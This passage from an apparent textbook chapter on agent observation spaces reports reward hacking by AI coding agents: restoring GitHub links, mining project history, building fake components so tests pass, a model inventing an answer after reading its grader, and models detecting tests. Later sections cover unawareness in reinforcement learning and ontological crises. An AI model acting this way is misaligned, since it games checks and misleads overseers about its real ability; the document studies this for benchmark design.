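An agent trained on such tasks can learn to look for the answer. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model trained with reinforcement learning and rewarded for completing tasks based on real software projects. The team had already closed the obvious leak by removing later commits and the workspace's link to the online copy of the project. In the later stages of training, the agent began to restore the link to GitHub or download the project's history with other tools. The team believed that nobody had reported this behaviour before.

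An agent might start searching online for fixes only late in training. Suppose that early on, it succeeds in 20% of its attempts to work out a fix and 5% of its attempts to find one online. Training then favours working it out. If practice with the tools raises these rates to 40% and 90%, training favours searching, although the reward has not changed.

The Qwen Team blocked any tool call that contained both a link to a code repository and the name of a program or command that can access the network, and told the agent why. They kept network access because agents need it to install software and read documentation. When they inspected runs by hand, they found that the block had effectively eliminated the behaviour. With the block in place, the model kept improving, and the average number of steps it took per task rose from 50 to 130.

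The rule matches text, so it would miss a copy of the fix on a website that is not a code repository. Agents do look in such places. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes a training run at Poolside, a company that develops coding models. The agent's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%, with no similar jump on other benchmarks, because it had been reading fixes in the project history. After the researchers removed that history, agents looked on GitHub. When the researchers blocked GitHub, agents tried web archives, another code-hosting site and registries that store old software releases, though not every attempt succeeded.

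Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that agents could find answers in the official versions of all four agent benchmarks it used, through either project history or web searches. The company removed the leaked history and checked its final runs with a language-model judge and by hand. It found no significant cheating of these kinds.

There is also evidence that reinforcement learning makes models more prone to specification gaming in general. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models before and after such training. Across eight test settings, the rate of gaming rose by between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Part of the increase may reflect greater skill, since some of the models from before training could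 not get far enough in the harder settings to cheat.

One of those settings leaked information because the workspace contained the grading program. The model had to complete a set of written tasks, but the file describing one of them was empty. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 opened the grading program and learned that it checked only the format of each answer. The model then invented a summary of an article that did not exist.

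### Cursor's audit

Cursor, which sells its own coding model, Composer, measured how much these leaks affect scores. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes the company's 2026 audit of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. A separate agent read each run without knowing whether it had passed, and judged whether the model had retrieved the known fix. The model had done so in 63% of the successful runs. Across all runs, it found the fix on the public web in 57% and in the project's history in 9%. Cursor's copies of the workspaces predated the patch that removed later history, so the history figure should be lower with up-to-date copies.

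Cursor then repeated the tests in a stricter set-up that replaced each project's history with a single commit and blocked network access except to approved sources of software packages. It did the same for SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages.

| Benchmark and model | Open workspace | Sealed workspace | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro, Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
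| Pro, Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| Multilingual, Opus 4.8 | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| Multilingual, Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| Multilingual, GPT-5.5 | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| Multilingual, Opus 4.6 | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

The leaks exaggerated the progress between models. On the multilingual benchmark, Opus 4.8 led the older Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points in the open workspace but by only 6.0 in the sealed one. Composer scored higher than Opus 4.6 when the workspace was open and lower when it was sealed.

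Composer's SWE-Bench Pro score dropped more than Opus 4.8's when the workspace was sealed, but Composer did not necessarily copy more, because it also had more failures for a leaked answer to correct. In the sealed workspace, Opus failed 27.0% of the tasks and Composer 46.0%. Opening the workspace eliminated a net 14.1/27.0 = 52% of Opus's failures and 20.7/46.0 = 45% of Composer's.

A model that copies a fix may still have been able to write one itself. Opus 4.8 solved about 637 of the 731 tasks in the open workspace and looked up the fix for about 401 of them. With the workspace sealed, it solved only about 103 fewer tasks. Even if it had looked up the fixes for all 103, it still solved about three quarters of the looked-up tasks without the answer.

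Cursor has a commercial interest in these results. It promotes its own benchmark, CursorBench, which uses private code and so has no public fixes to find. However, it reported that its own model had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI, which maintains SWE-Bench Pro, report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that an unnamed leading model copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved 237 of those tasks (68%). They also cite a separate repair of the benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, in which blocking the leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes.

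How often agents look up the answer varies widely. When Dan and colleagues left the network open for Claude Opus 5, it contacted code-hosting sites in only 32 of 642 runs and downloaded the task's own project in 25. The model and many of the task descriptions differed from those in Cursor's audit, so comparing the two results directly cannot explain why the rates differ. Jain notes that prompts also matter, since attempts to cheat increased when Cursor told the model to keep working without stopping. Sealing the workspace also removes legitimate help, such as online documentation, and losing that help may account for part of the drop in scores.

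### Protecting the grader

Sealing the agent's workspace does not protect the grading program. The original SWE-Bench Pro grader ran in the workspace the agent had just used. To test this arrangement, Dan and colleagues wrote a script that left the project's source code alone but replaced Python with a program that printed "PASSED". The script got full marks by changing the evidence without improving the outcome, as the agent in the tomato garden did by putting a bucket over its head.

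Real agents did something similar after the researchers closed the network. When they could not download a software component, some built a fake one outside the project's files. Gemini 3.8 Flash did this in three tasks, and Opus 5 and a model called Inkling did it too. Their code passed the tests in their own workspaces but failed when the researchers copied only the changes to the project into a fresh workspace and ran the tests there. The benchmark now uses this procedure as standard.

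Dan and colleagues also repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, many of which had rejected correct solutions. Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the remaining 642 without network access. Strong models therefore no longer need to look up these answers during the test, but they may have memorised some of them, because the fixes were public before the models were trained.

The tests still check too little in some tasks. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) sampled 100 of the repaired tasks and confirmed that wrong solutions could pass in 23 of them. One solution was supposed to rewrite any search query, but contained only a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Blocking the network would not help, because the fault is in what the grader checks.

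Another approach is to leave a way to cheat in the workspace and record which agents use it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) modifies 89 command-line tasks so that the benchmark can detect when an agent opens a hidden solution or the hidden tests. Each detection is a real case of cheating, but agents can also cheat in ways the benchmark doesn't detect, so the measured rate is a minimum for the true rate.

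### When looking up a fix is good engineering

A developer who finds that a colleague has already fixed a bug should normally use that fix. Searching a project's history and reading other people's code are ordinary parts of the job, and a useful coding agent should do both. Whether this behaviour counts as specification gaming depends on what the designer wanted. SWE-bench uses old bugs to estimate how well an agent would fix new ones, which have no later commit containing the fix. A score that comes from copying such commits is therefore weak evidence of how well the agent would do on new bugs.

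Designers can check a workspace by comparing its contents with the information the agent would have when doing the job for real. The agent would have the project's earlier history, the documentation of the software it uses, and solutions to similar problems, but not the fix, which would not exist yet. If a customer's bug already has a published fix, the agent should find it.

Adams and colleagues describe a harder case, in which an agent had to reproduce an image-rendering program and found a similar program on its author's website. The program it found helped, but was not a direct copy of what the task required. The researchers were reluctant to call this cheating, because recognising that a problem resembles a solved one is an important engineering skill. By the test above, the agent did nothing wrong, but a designer who wanted to measure whether it could write such a program unaided would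 have to block its access to the website.

The designer can also tell the agent not to copy existing solutions. Adams and colleagues added a sentence to the SWE-Bench Pro prompts telling agents not to use online solutions to the task or copy them from elsewhere in the project. In early tests on a version of their model that was especially prone to cheating, this reduced the copying but did not stop it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues likewise found that explicit prohibitions reduce specification gaming but do not eliminate it. A clear rule still has some value when the agent breaks it, because the designer can penalise the copying without punishing the agent for misunderstanding an ambiguous task.

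### The harness as part of the observation space

A language model can use tools only through a harness, the program that sends it text, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. The harness also controls how much of the earlier conversation the model receives at each step. Two harnesses can therefore give the same model different observation spaces in the same environment.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives an example from September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many levels a model completes and how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the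 model's private reasoning between steps and condenses the conversation when it gets long. The table shows the scores at each reasoning-effort setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The headline scores, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, are the best results for each harness and come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, the gap is 35.9 points. With the Provider Adapter, the effort setting barely mattered, and even without extra reasoning the model scored well above its best Standard result. The best Provider Adapter run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

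OpenAI had reported the same kind of effect two months earlier for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI said the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and, once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, also dropped the oldest messages. The model could see its recent moves but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. Keeping the reasoning and condensing old messages raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from the higher score, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra support the explanation.

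A single frame of a game may not show which rules the player has already tested, so the player needs a memory, like the robot in the office corridor where many places look the same. The Provider Adapter does not leak the answer, since everything it preserves comes from the model's own experience of the game. ARC Prize withheld that help in the Standard harness to give every company's model the same simple interface, and because it thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games by choosing what to write down. It now publishes both scores, because the Standard score compares models under equal conditions and the Provider Adapter score measures what a model can do with the memory its developer designed for it.

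Readers can easily confuse scores from different harnesses. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, reports that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison in its own coverage.

The harness matters less for some tasks. Dan and colleagues ran three models with three harnesses each on the 642 repaired coding tasks. The best and worst harness differed by less than 2 points for two of the models and by 7.5 points for the third, Inkling. Coding agents may depend less on the harness's memory because their earlier work stays in files they can reread.

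### Observations that reveal a test

An agent can sometimes infer from its observations that it is in a test. Jain describes a task based on a 2019 bug in jq, a program for processing data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed in its workspace, but that copy worked correctly because Cursor had built the workspace after the developers fixed the bug. The agent inferred that someone had already solved the problem and started looking for the solution. Removing the project's history would have left this clue in place.

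A program can respond to such clues without understanding what a test is. An early example comes from research on digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. In work connected with a 2001 paper by Wilke and colleagues on high mutation rates, Charles Ofria wanted to prevent the organisms from evolving to replicate faster. The system moved each new mutant to a separate test environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates in the main population still rose eventually, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them.

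Ofria then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the main one. This helped, but some organisms evolved to speed up only part of the time. An organism that did so half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could then replicate faster. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects such stories, which researchers had previously passed on mostly by word of mouth.

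Language models can often tell a test from real use when asked. In 2025, Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. Performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher "evaluation" score to a randomly chosen test transcript than to a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best result was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents using tools.

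Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in *EvalDetectBench* with newer models and 746 transcripts. They chose up to five questions for each model from a list of 20, because a question that worked well for one model could work poorly for another. The twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

Measurements of how well models recognise tests partly reflect the writing style of the model in the transcript. In one experiment, six models judged how much real conversations with each of the six resembled tests. All six rated the conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like. The identity of the model in the transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, when ideally it would explain none. Li and colleagues found that this effect could change which model seemed best at recognising tests, and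 they adjust for it.

The models' internal activity supports the same conclusion. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier reading this activity distinguished test prompts from prompts in real use for all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7 at each model's best layer.

Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted or act on it. They cite an analysis by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote about being in an evaluation in up to a third of runs where it schemed. Anthropic reported that the rate of such remarks by its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. Models can also recognise a test without writing about it. When other researchers changed the internal activity associated with this recognition, the models'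 behaviour on safety tests changed too, so a good result on such a test may partly depend on the model detecting it.

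## Agents that learn variables they were not given

When an observation space lacks something the agent needs, the designer usually has to notice and add it. A few researchers have instead designed agents that can discover during learning that their model is incomplete, and then extend it.

*Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that grows barley and chooses the seed and fertiliser each season. After several harvests it has a good idea of what works, but one year its seemingly best choices produce a poor, deformed crop. A neighbouring farmer explains that a fungus, which spreads in high temperatures, has infected the plants, and recommends fungicide. The agent could express its uncertainty about how much each fertiliser helps as a probability. But until the neighbour spoke, it was unaware of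 the fungus, because its model had no variable for it, and unaware that it could apply fungicide.

### Why Bayes' rule cannot add a variable

Suppose the farming agent considers two explanations for a bad harvest, poor seed (probability 0.6) and too little fertiliser (0.4). A deformed crop is unlikely under either, with a probability of 0.01 for poor seed and 0.02 for too little fertiliser. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the probability of the evidence:

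- poor seed: 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006
- too little fertiliser: 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008

Dividing by the total, 0.014, gives probabilities of 43% and 57%. These add up to 100%, so the fungus still has zero probability. Additional deformed crops would only move probability between the two wrong explanations.

The low total suggests that the model may be missing something, although unlikely events do happen. The agent could reserve some probability for "something else", but it would have no basis for estimating how likely "something else" is to deform a crop. It also could not work out from that label that it should buy fungicide.

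Once the agent hears about the fungus, it needs a new set of probabilities. Karni and Vierø (2013) proposed a rule, known as reverse Bayesianism, that preserves the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities. If the agent gives the fungus a probability of 30%, poor seed and too little fertiliser share the other 70% in their old ratio of 3 to 4, so they get 30% and 40%. The rule does not determine how much probability the fungus should get. *Open-minded updatelessness*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes the change to new probabilities as specifying a new prior rather than updating the old one on evidence.

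The agent should sometimes change the old ratios. For example, if it blamed earlier poor harvests on the fertiliser and now learns that a fungus could have caused them, its evidence against the fertiliser is weaker than it seemed.

### How an agent discovers a gap

The 2018 farming agent made a single decision each season. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) extended the approach to tasks with many steps. In a factored Markov decision process, the state is a list of variables. The agent learns which variables affect the reward and, for each action, which variables affect the next value of each variable.

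In one of their tasks, a robot has to buy coffee from a café and bring it to its owner. Without an umbrella, the robot gets wet if it is raining. The full task has six yes-or-no variables: whether the owner has coffee, whether the robot has coffee, whether it is raining, whether the robot is wet, whether the robot has an umbrella, and which of two places the robot is in. The four actions are moving, buying coffee, delivering it and getting the umbrella. At first, the agent knows only one variable, whether the owner has coffee, and one action, moving. It cannot observe a variable or take an action that it is unaware of.

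An expert who knows the whole task watches the agent and gives advice only if more than ten steps have passed since the last advice, the agent is doing badly, and a better action exists. The expert names an action that would have been better on the previous step. If that action, such as "buy coffee", is new to the agent, the agent adds it to its list and can try it from then on.

The expert refers to "the last step" without describing the situation. A full description might include dozens of variables that the agent doesn't know, while a description using only the variables it does know might make the advice false. The agent provisionally assumes that the advice applies in every state that looks the same to it. It also records the weaker conclusion that the advice is right in at least one such state.

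The provisional assumption can lead to a contradiction, which reveals a missing variable. Suppose the expert says at the café that buying coffee is better than moving, and later says at the owner's office that moving is better than buying coffee. The agent can't observe its location, so the two situations look identical and the advice seems to conflict. The agent drops its provisional assumption but keeps the weaker conclusions, which can both be true. It then asks which variable had different values on the two occasions. The expert answers "location", and the agent adds that variable to its model. (McCallum's agents dealt with look-alike states by splitting them according to their history, which adds no new variable.)

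Rewards can also show that the agent is missing a variable. The agent assumes that the state fully determines the reward. If delivering the coffee earns a reward of 1 on one occasion and 0.8 on another, and everything the agent can observe is the same, its current variables cannot explain the difference. It therefore asks the expert for another variable that affects the reward, and the expert might tell it to track whether the robot is wet. In a task with random rewards, the agent would sometimes ask for another variable when none was missing.

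### What the agent keeps from its old model

When the agent learns of a new action, it starts a model of that action's effects and leaves the rest unchanged. A new variable is harder to add because the agent's records don't contain its past values. The agent could estimate them, but it would have to go through its entire history repeatedly. It could also test models that include the new variable on recent records only, and test the other models on all records, but this tends to favour the models tested on less data.

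Innes and Lascarides's agent instead discards its old records and keeps the conclusions it drew from them. Suppose the agent is 80% sure that whether it gets wet depends on the rain alone, and 20% sure that this depends on nothing it can observe. When the agent learns about the umbrella, it moves 10% of each hypothesis's probability, the share used in the experiments, to a new version that includes the umbrella. The hypothesis that both the rain and the umbrella matter therefore starts at 8%.

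| What getting wet depends on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 80% | 72% |
| Nothing | 20% | 18% |
| Rain and umbrella | – | 8% |
| Umbrella | – | 2% |

The two old hypotheses keep their ratio of 4 to 1, as Karni and Vierø propose. The new ones start with low probability because the method favours simple models, but new experience can quickly raise it.

The agent also converts its old estimates of each action's effects into a small number of imaginary observations, which real ones gradually outweigh. It keeps its old estimates of each state's value. In effect, it assumes that the new variable makes no difference until experience shows otherwise.

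### When the agent reaches a good policy

Innes and Lascarides prove that the agent's average loss compared with the best policy eventually falls below the level the expert tolerates, however little the agent knew at the start. The proof requires that:

- the task has a finite number of states and actions, and the best policy always reaches the end of an episode
- the expert knows the whole task, cooperates and is never wrong
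- every variable matters, meaning that some pair of states differs only in that variable and calls for different actions

The expert's standards therefore limit what the agent learns. In the coffee task, an agent with a very tolerant expert never learned about the umbrella, because its policy was already good enough for the expert to stay silent. Not knowing about the umbrella made little difference to the agent's total reward.

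The second task, Factory, is much larger. The agent has to shape, paint and connect two parts to make a product of the requested quality. The agent starts with one variable, whether the parts are connected, and four of the 14 actions, so the only goal in its first model is to connect the parts. The full task has 14 variables and 774,144 state-action pairs, or 55,296 states, although Innes and Lascarides loosely describe it as around a million.

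They compared the standard agent with several others on both tasks. One discarded its model and value estimates after every discovery, another knew the best policy from the start and followed it except for occasional random actions, and a third always acted at random. They also varied the expert's tolerance. The standard agent converged on the best policy in both tasks. The agent that started again after each discovery did too, but more slowly. The expert's tolerance mattered more in Factory than in the coffee task, probably because there was more to discover.

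The experiments did not include a comparison agent that began with all the variables and actions but still had to learn their effects, so they do not show how much the agent lost by starting unaware. The expert was a program that could calculate the best action in every state, and a designer with such a program could copy its policy. The method would be more useful with a person who can recognise a mistake but cannot list everything relevant in advance. However, people sometimes give wrong advice, and the proof does not allow for this.

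The agent can also observe a new variable as soon as it learns the variable's name. A real robot without a rain sensor could learn the word "raining" and add it to its world model, but it would still not know when it was raining. It might need new hardware to add the variable to its observation space.

### Searching for unknown actions

An agent without an expert has to search on its own. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) gives the agent a special "explore" action, which leaves the state unchanged but sometimes reveals an action the agent did not know about. The agent is aware that it may be missing actions, but does not know which ones.

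The difficulty of the search depends on D(j, t), the probability that the t-th attempt at exploring reveals a new action when j actions remain to be found and all earlier attempts have failed. This probability rises for someone looking for the power button on a new phone, as they rule out more places. It stays constant for a robot that tests random movements, and it may fall for a mathematician looking for a proof, since each failure makes it more likely that no proof exists.

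Halpern and colleagues prove that an agent can learn a near-optimal policy if the sum D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) + … grows without limit. If the sum is finite and no single attempt is certain to succeed, no algorithm can guarantee that the agent will learn one. The table shows the probability that one missing action is still undiscovered after a given number of attempts.

| Chance of success on attempt t | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
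|---|---|---|---|
| 1/20 every time | 60% | 0.6% | almost 0 |
| 1/(t + 1) | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1/(t + 1)² | 55% | 50.5% | 50.05% |

In the last row, the chance that all t attempts fail is (t + 2) / (2(t + 1)), which always stays above one half. Even if the agent explores forever, it has only an even chance of finding the action. Knowing that exactly one action is missing and how much reward it would bring does not help.

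The sum also determines how long learning takes. If it grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of attempts, as in the first two rows, the agent can learn in time polynomial in the size of the problem and the precision required. If it grows much more slowly, learning is possible but can take exponential time.

The URMAX algorithm assumes that anything the agent has not tried enough gives the highest possible reward, so the agent tries it. It stops exploring in a state once the sum of the discovery probabilities there reaches ln(4N/δ), where N is the number of states and δ is the acceptable probability of failure. With 10 states and δ = 0.05, the sum has to reach about 6.7. This takes 134 attempts in each state if every attempt has a 1/20 chance of discovery, and about 1,200 if the chance on attempt t is 1/(t + 1).

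The designer has to supply D, which is a weakness because someone who doesn't know what is missing will usually have trouble estimating how hard it is to find. If the estimate is too optimistic, the agent will stop exploring too soon.

*MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (Rong, Halpern and Saxena, 2020) applied the idea to a humanoid robot learning to walk. Each of the robot's actions was a sequence of short commands. Sequences of up to eight commands, with 10 possible commands, would give about 111 million actions, most of which would make the robot fall over. The robot started with few useful actions and searched for more. It learned to walk forwards and backwards, and some of its gaits resembled human walking. This is unawareness in a looser sense, because a program could list every sequence in advance. The robot lacked information about which ones were useful.

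An agent that explores in this way can discover actions but not variables. Innes and colleagues argue that a farmer would be unlikely to discover the concept of a fungus by continuing to plant crops, so the agent needs someone to tell it about the variables it is missing.

An agent also needs a reason to look for something it cannot describe. An ordinary agent explores to answer questions that its model already contains. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) points out that such an agent never considers that its current beliefs might be incomplete, even if it has repeatedly had to abandon earlier ones. The paper adds a number, v*, for the subjective value of learning something unforeseeable. If v* is 50 points, a 5% chance of such a discovery could justify giving up as much as 2.5 points of ordinary reward. The agent cannot calculate v* from its model, because the model does not contain what would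 be discovered.

### Valuing a state the agent has never met

*When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) considers an agent that reaches a state it did not know existed. The agent knows which actions it can take but has no estimate of their value in that state. Zhu, Yang and colleagues call this scenario completely untouched in reinforcement learning, although Halpern and colleagues had already allowed for agents that start unaware of some states.

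The rule starts each action's value in a new state at that action's average value across the known states. On its first visit, the agent takes the action with the highest average. If waiting averages 4 points and firing the engine averages 5, it fires the engine. From then on, it adjusts its estimates for the new state in the usual way.

The learning algorithm is optimistic in that it keeps its estimates at or above the true values, so that the agent does not dismiss a good option too early. An average over known states is high enough only if new states are worth no more than that average. Zhu and colleagues assume this is true with high probability and call it the homeland condition.

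They measure performance by regret, the total reward the agent loses compared with the best policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they prove that with high probability the regret is at most

√(H³SAT) + H⁴SA + H²S√T

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode and T the number of episodes. None of the terms grows faster than √T, so the average loss per episode approaches zero. In a long enough run, four times as many episodes would roughly halve the limit on the average loss.

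The last term is the extra cost of starting unaware. Zhu and colleagues describe their bound as comparable to those for agents that know every state from the start. However, the last term is no larger than the first only if the number of actions is at least H × S. Few practical tasks have so many. The coffee task has 64 states and 4 actions, so with episodes of 20 steps the last term would be about 18 times the first. (The bound is an upper limit, so the actual loss could be much smaller.)

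The proof also assumes that every action in every state has some chance of leading directly to any other state, so the agent will probably find every state within the first √T episodes, or 100 episodes in a run of 10,000. This removes the problem that Halpern and colleagues identified, in which a discovery is so unlikely that the agent may never make it. The assumption does not hold for a spacecraft, which cannot reach any planet in a single step.

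A new state is also easier to handle than a new variable. The spacecraft detects immediately that it is in a new state, and its old states are unaffected. But the fungus adds a variable that splits each of the farming agent's existing states into two, one with the fungus and one without, and the agent has been treating the two as the same.

### What happens to the goal

In the coffee and Factory tasks, the agent kept receiving the true reward as its model grew, so it could learn how each new variable affected the reward. A designer may instead define an agent's goal in terms of the agent's first model. If the agent later replaces that model, the goal may no longer refer to anything. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis, using "ontology" to mean the agent's model of its environment.

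One of his examples is an agent that must keep part of a room at a certain temperature, which its designer defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent replaces classical physics with quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as basic objects. It then has to work out which of the new model's states count as the right temperature.

Defining the goal in terms of observations would avoid an ontological crisis, because the agent's observations stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the agent may manipulate its reward signal, as with the bucket in the tomato garden. Hibbard defines goals over states of the world, which removes that incentive but leaves the agent open to an ontological crisis.

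de Blanc suggests translating the goal by matching the two models. His method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states:

1. For each state in the new model, assign a probability to each state in the old one. This is the map from new to old. Make a second map from old to new in the same way.
2. Predict the effect of each action in the new model by a detour. Convert the new state to old ones, apply the old model and convert the result back. Measure how far this is from the new model's own prediction.
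3. Do the same in the other direction, and also compare what the two models predict the sensors will show.
4. Adjust both maps to make the total mismatch as small as possible.
5. Value each new state by the average value of the old states it maps to, weighted by the probabilities.

He tested the method on an agent in a corridor. The agent can move left or right, and it observes only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. In its first model the corridor has four squares, and the agent's goal is to stand at the right end, which is worth 1. The agent then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best map from ten attempts was as follows.

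| Square in the new model | Matching square in the old model | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

The agent should still stand at the right end, as most people would expect. If the goal had instead been worth 1 on the old square 2, the new square 2 would be worth 1 and the middle square about 0.5.

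de Blanc observes that converting a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true at the ends of the corridor, but the middle square of the new model comes back as itself only 28% of the time. The method also found several different solutions depending on where it started, and in a larger problem these could give the agent different goals.

He calls the method ad hoc and offers it as a way to open the discussion. It would take too much computation for large models, and it assumes that the agent's sensors and actions never change, so it does not cover a robot that receives a new sensor. He also questions whether the agent should treat uncertainty about which model is right separately from uncertainty about the state within a model. A designer could instead write one large model, give values to only some of its states and have the agent generalise to the rest.

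A more basic objection is that the translated goal still omits distinctions that the old model lacked. Suppose the cleaning robot's first model has two states, "dirt" and "no dirt", and its goal gives 10 points for "no dirt". The robot then learns that dirt can be under the rug, so its new model has three states: visible dirt, hidden dirt and a clean room. Hidden dirt and a clean room produce the same camera image, so the map that best fits the images matches both to "no dirt", and the translated goal gives 10 points for each.

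The robot can now represent hidden dirt, but its goal still gives it no reason to avoid hiding dirt. Both models predict what the camera will show, and neither includes the owner's reasons for wanting a clean room. The owner would have to tell the robot that hiding dirt earns no reward, much as the expert in the coffee task can name a missing variable when the agent asks what affects its reward.

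## Robots that find a missing feature through human corrections

The coffee-delivery agent learned about missing variables from an expert who could name them. Someone with a robot arm at home may not be able to name them, but can push the arm when it does something wrong. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) studied such pushes with a seven-jointed arm that carries a cup to a table. The arm plans the path with the lowest cost, where cost is reward with its sign reversed. The cost is a weighted sum of features, such as the height of the cup above the table. The designer chooses the features, and the robot learns their weights from people.

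When a person pushes the arm, the usual method bends the planned path in the direction of the push and treats the result as the path the person wanted. The robot then changes its weights:

new weights = old weights − α × (features of bent path − features of planned path)

Here α controls the size of the change. A push towards the table lowers the height feature, so the weight on height rises and the robot carries the cup lower from then on.

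Learning from corrections goes wrong when no feature measures what the person cares about. Suppose height is the only feature, and the person turns the robot's hand to keep the cup upright. The turn also lowers the hand a little, so the height feature falls by 0.5. If the step size α is 0.4, the weight on height rises by 0.2. The robot now carries the cup lower, but no more upright than before. When Bobu and colleagues tried something similar, the robot learned false weights for height and its path oscillated.

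### How well the known features explain a push

The robot needs a model of how people choose their pushes. In the standard one,

P(push) ∝ exp(−β × cost)

where the cost includes the person's effort. If β is zero, every push is equally likely. If β is large, the person nearly always chooses a push with close to the lowest cost. Earlier methods fixed β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues estimate it from what the person does and use it as a measure of confidence. If β is low for every possible weighting of the known features, the robot is probably missing one. (The weights need a fixed overall size, because doubling all of them would have the same effect as doubling β.)

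Checking every weighting takes too long while the arm is moving, so they use a shortcut. They assume that the person first decides how to change the known features and then looks for the easiest push that does it. The estimate is

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

where u is the actual push, u\* is the weakest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions in a push, and λ is the weight on effort.

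For example, suppose a push has two dimensions, down and sideways, λ is 1, and height is the only feature.

| Push | ‖u‖² | ‖u\*‖² | β̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 down, 1 sideways | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 1 down, 3 sideways | 10 | 1 | 0.11 |

Both pushes take the same effort, but most of the second push doesn't change the height, so a wish to change the height explains that push poorly.

To find out which values of β̂ count as low, Bobu and colleagues told 12 people what to correct and recorded their pushes. They then calculated β̂ with and without the relevant feature in the robot's list, and found that it was significantly higher with the feature. The robot uses these records to estimate the probability that its features explain a new push, and multiplies the change in its weights by that probability. If the probability is 0.1, the mistaken change to the height weight is 0.02 instead of 0.2.

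Another 12 people corrected the robot in four tasks, two where it carried the cup too high and two where it held the cup at the wrong angle. In one task of each kind, the robot lacked the relevant feature. In those tasks, the robot that estimated its confidence ended up significantly closer to the intended behaviour than one with a fixed β. When the robot had the feature, there was no significant difference. Participants also reported that the robot that estimated its confidence made fewer unwanted changes to parts of the task that had been right. This method stops the robot from learning the wrong thing, but it doesn't give the robot a way to learn that the cup should be upright.

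### Teaching the missing feature

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, take the next step and use low confidence as a reason to ask for help. Their method works as follows:

1. The person pushes the arm, and the robot estimates β. If β is above a threshold, the robot updates its weights as usual.
2. If β is below the threshold, the robot asks for feature traces. In each trace, the person guides the arm from a state where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach closeness to a laptop, they place the robot's hand above the laptop and move it away until the distance seems safe, then repeat this in other directions and at other heights.
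3. A neural network learns to calculate the feature, a number φ(s) between 0 and 1, from the raw state s.
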